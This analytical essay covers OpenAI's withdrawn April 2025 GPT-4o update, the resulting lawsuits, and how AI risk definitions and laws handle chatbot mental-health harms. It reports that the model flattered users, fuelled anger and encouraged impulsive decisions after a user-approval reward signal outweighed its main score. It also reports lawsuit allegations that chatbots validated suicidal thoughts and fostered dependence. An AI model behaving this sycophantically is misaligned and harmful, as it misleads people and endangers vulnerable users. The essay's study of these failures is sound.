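On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model too eager to please, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

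A sycophantic chatbot can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, because it may agree with beliefs that a friend or doctor would question. But this harm happens to one person at a time, in private conversations, and the chatbot doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Most definitions of high-risk AI therefore leave this harm out.

### Why OpenAI released the update

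OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers, and making high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main score has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main score's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

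OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

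OpenAI tested the model's answers to questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than users who might be harmed. For its most advanced models, the company also checked for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

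Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But that guidance had little effect without a test to enforce it.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives these totals:

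| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure distress among users and do not show that ChatGPT caused any of it. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app counts the same as someone whose condition got worse during a conversation. Adding the rows would also count some people twice, because one person can show several signs.

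The estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that they may change materially as the company's methods improve, and that a useful detector for such rare conversations will produce some false positives. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are suicidal, and a detector finds 900 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,899 people, more than half of whom would not be suicidal.

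Even so, small effects could matter at this scale. If ChatGPT harmed one in 1,000 of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,200 people in that week. If it helped one in 100, that would be 12,000. OpenAI's estimates can't show whether either rate is close to the truth.

### Studies of harm and benefit

The best evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress comes from a tool built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Some of the difference may come from receiving attention or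 expecting to improve. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects people who use it alone.

Evidence on general-purpose chatbots is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

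*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, helps explain why user approval was a poor safety check by showing that people can prefer answers that serve them worse. Across the 11 models tested, AI endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments did not study mental illness.

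Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots may have had harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff can record only what they hear about, or lower, because some of these patients might have become just as ill without using a chatbot.

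Supervised chatbots can help some people, and sycophantic ones can plausibly harm others, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often general-purpose chatbots cause or prevent mental health crises.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and defective design. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update can't have contributed to his death.

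In a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from his conversations. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and objected that it blamed Adam for breaking the terms of use.

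Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be largely accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still encourage dependence in between, and a count of referrals doesn't measure the effect of the rest of the conversation.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2026, the California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

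Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is an open legal question. Strict product liability can make a company pay for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care, but it generally doesn't apply to services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that features which encourage emotional intimacy are design defects.

Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who were not users. One case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was a threat. The son's estate has filed a separate federal suit. OpenAI argued that this suit should be dismissed because of the parallel state case, but the court refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations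 are true.

### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, some of which act as friends or romantic partners. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued its founders and Google, which had close ties to Character Technologies. The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not a product. Google also argued that it had not made or distributed the app.

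In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was ruling on whether the case could proceed and did not find that the app caused the death.

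The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Garcia's case ended on 15 October in a dismissal that prevents her from bringing the same claims again. The court record doesn't include the settlement terms. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed court dockets and concluded that, as of 25 October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

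State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase use and build dependence. Moen found no rulings in the state cases he reviewed.

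### How each definition would have rated the update

This table applies the three kinds of definition to what OpenAI could have known in April 2025. It splits the person-centred approach in two because the broad definition and the actual rules lead to different results.

| Approach | Main question | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Institution-centred | Could the update cost the company money, users or reputation? | Low |
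| Person-centred definition | Could it damage users' health? | High enough to require testing |
| Person-centred rules | Does it have a listed use or help make a consequential decision? | Not covered |
| Society-centred | Could it cause a catastrophe or spread serious harm through society? | Below the threshold, or disputed |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because the EU, Canada and Colorado all wrote rules meant to protect people. But Canada and Colorado regulate decisions about people, which leaves out conversations with a chatbot. The EU's list includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words. The EU also bans manipulative AI that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover an extreme case, but it would be hard to apply to a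 model that is merely too agreeable.

EU law could be stricter with a chatbot like Therabot than with a general-purpose one. A tool sold to treat depression may be a medical device, which can make it high risk under the AI Act. A general-purpose chatbot has no medical purpose, so its provider can avoid that classification even if far more people discuss their depression with it.

Rules focused on harm to society gave OpenAI little reason to hold back the update. Its own framework covered harm on a far larger scale, and under California's later law, SB 53, suicides linked to a chatbot would normally count as separate incidents, each well below the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk is the most promising of the three because it includes harm to public health, but the duties attached to it began only in August 2025.

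### Engagement as revenue and as a cost

A chatbot company benefits from keeping people talking, because regular users are more likely to pay for a subscription. Suppose a company has 20 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. If a more agreeable model persuades an extra 1% of them to stay, the company earns another $48 million a year. If each lawsuit costs the company $2 million on average, the agreeable model is profitable unless it leads to at least 24 lawsuits a year, and harm to users who never sue doesn't affect the calculation.

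There is no evidence that OpenAI made such a calculation. It withdrew an update that users seemed to like, long before any court could have forced it to. Concern for its reputation may have contributed to the decision, since users had been sharing absurd examples of the model's flattery online. An institution-centred definition can therefore protect people when a fault is embarrassing and easy to see. It offers less protection when a model gradually isolates one teenager, because nobody else may read the conversation until after a death.

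The costs to a company can eventually be large. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, years after it had designed its product, though it is unclear how much of its costs came from lawsuits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* lists legal trouble among the causes, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

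Litigation also gives companies a reason not to measure harm. Lawyers can use estimates like those OpenAI published in October 2025 to argue that a company knew its users were at risk. A company that made no such estimates would have users who were no safer, but it would have less to explain in court.

### New tests, laws and inquiries

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It also introduced parental controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations. These tests matter because the lawsuits concern months of use rather than single answers.

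OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. On self-harm and suicide, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. The company chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in normal use. But OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer, with advice from clinicians, who agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The tests measure what the model writes, not whether users recover.

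California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar but narrower law.

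SB 243 has no severity threshold, so one injured person is enough. Its definition of a chatbot depends on what the system can do rather than the purpose its provider declares. The definition excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service, but it probably covers a general chatbot that people also treat as a friend.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

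### Product safety or severe-risk rules

One view is that these harms belong with ordinary product safety, like faulty brakes or a badly labelled medicine. A carmaker has to deal with a defect long before it has killed 50 people in one crash. Product safety law also allows a design to be compared with a safer alternative, such as a chatbot that ends a romantic role-play when a child mentions suicide. This approach would let severe-risk teams concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks.

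The opposing view is that severe-risk frameworks can stop a release, which product law often cannot do. The Raine case has not reached a verdict more than a year after the family sued, and the Garcia case ended without a finding on what caused the boy's death. Private settlements can also leave other families and researchers without the evidence. If companies had to count mental health harms in the same framework as cyberattacks, their leaders would have to consider those harms before launch.

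The number of users supports this view. Suppose a fault seriously worsens the condition of one user in 100,000. It would have a 99% chance of affecting nobody in a trial with 1,000 people, but it would harm 8,000 of 800 million users. That total could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but the harm would probably not meet the framework's requirement that it be immediate or impossible to remedy, because the company could correct the model.

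The same calculation also supports product safety, since a pre-release test would almost certainly miss the fault whichever framework required it. Medicines regulators have this problem with rare side effects, so they collect reports after a drug goes on sale. A chatbot regulator could do the same, and could require companies to add up related injuries across all their users. On balance, product safety seems the better framework, as long as its tests can block a launch. OpenAI's promise after the withdrawal was a step in that direction, but the company can change its policy and decides for itself whether a model has passed.

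Starting in July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An increase could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. To know which, someone would have to find out what happened to users after the referral, and many people would not want a chatbot company to follow up with them.
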